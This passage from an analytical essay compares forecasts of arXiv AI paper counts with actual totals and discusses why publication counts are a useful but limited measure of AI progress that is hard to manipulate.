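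Their three models project between 0.34 and 1.74 million papers for 2035, a fivefold range. If the increase for January to October holds for all of 2026, that year will have about 187,000 papers. Output would then have to grow 7% a year to reach the low projection and 28% a year to reach the high one. Both rates are plausible given the past few years, and a logistic ceiling could lower the total further. The interval around any one model's projection leaves out the uncertainty about which growth law is right.

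An older estimate held up better. Krenn and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the monthly number of AI papers on arXiv was doubling about every 23 months, or growing 44% a year. They combined several AI and machine learning categories, so the artificial intelligence category alone offers only a rough check. That category had 14,805 papers in 2022. Doubling every 23 months would have brought it to about 43,800 in 2025, and the actual number was 44,832.

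The close match depends partly on the starting year. Starting from 12,520 papers in 2021, the same growth rate gives 53,200 for 2025, 19% too many, because the category grew only 18% in 2022. The longer trend was still a better guide here than the latest change. A forecaster who assumed growth would stay at 18% would have predicted 24,500 papers for 2025, 45% too few.

Even good forecasts of paper counts reveal little about AI progress. Krenn and colleagues' growth rate fits both the years when OpenAI's loss barely moved and the years when test scores rose faster. The growth rate of science as a whole has also changed repeatedly. The supplement to *Growth rates of modern science* models UK publications in eight segments, each with its own rate.

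### The case for keeping counts

Publication counts have advantages over direct measures of AI progress. arXiv's monthly record goes back to 1991, and anyone can download it and repeat an analysis at little cost. OpenAI's loss record is public only because the company chose to release it, and Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share such data. Capability tests cost more to run, and developers have to replace them as models approach the maximum score.

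One actor would also find it hard to hide a change in the total, because a company can withhold its own papers but cannot stop thousands of other groups from posting theirs. Inflating the total is hard too, because arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month. Posting OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in one month would have taken 361 submitters. A small category is easier to distort, so an analyst should check how many authors and institutions account for a rise.

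Paper counts are most useful alongside measures that have different weaknesses. A surge in papers while loss and test scores stay on trend may mean only that papers have become easier to write. If loss improves suddenly while AI papers keep growing at their old rate, as in 2026, the cause may be unpublished work or one company's decision about what to train. Authors per paper, computing budgets and dated records of internal research would help distinguish these explanations.
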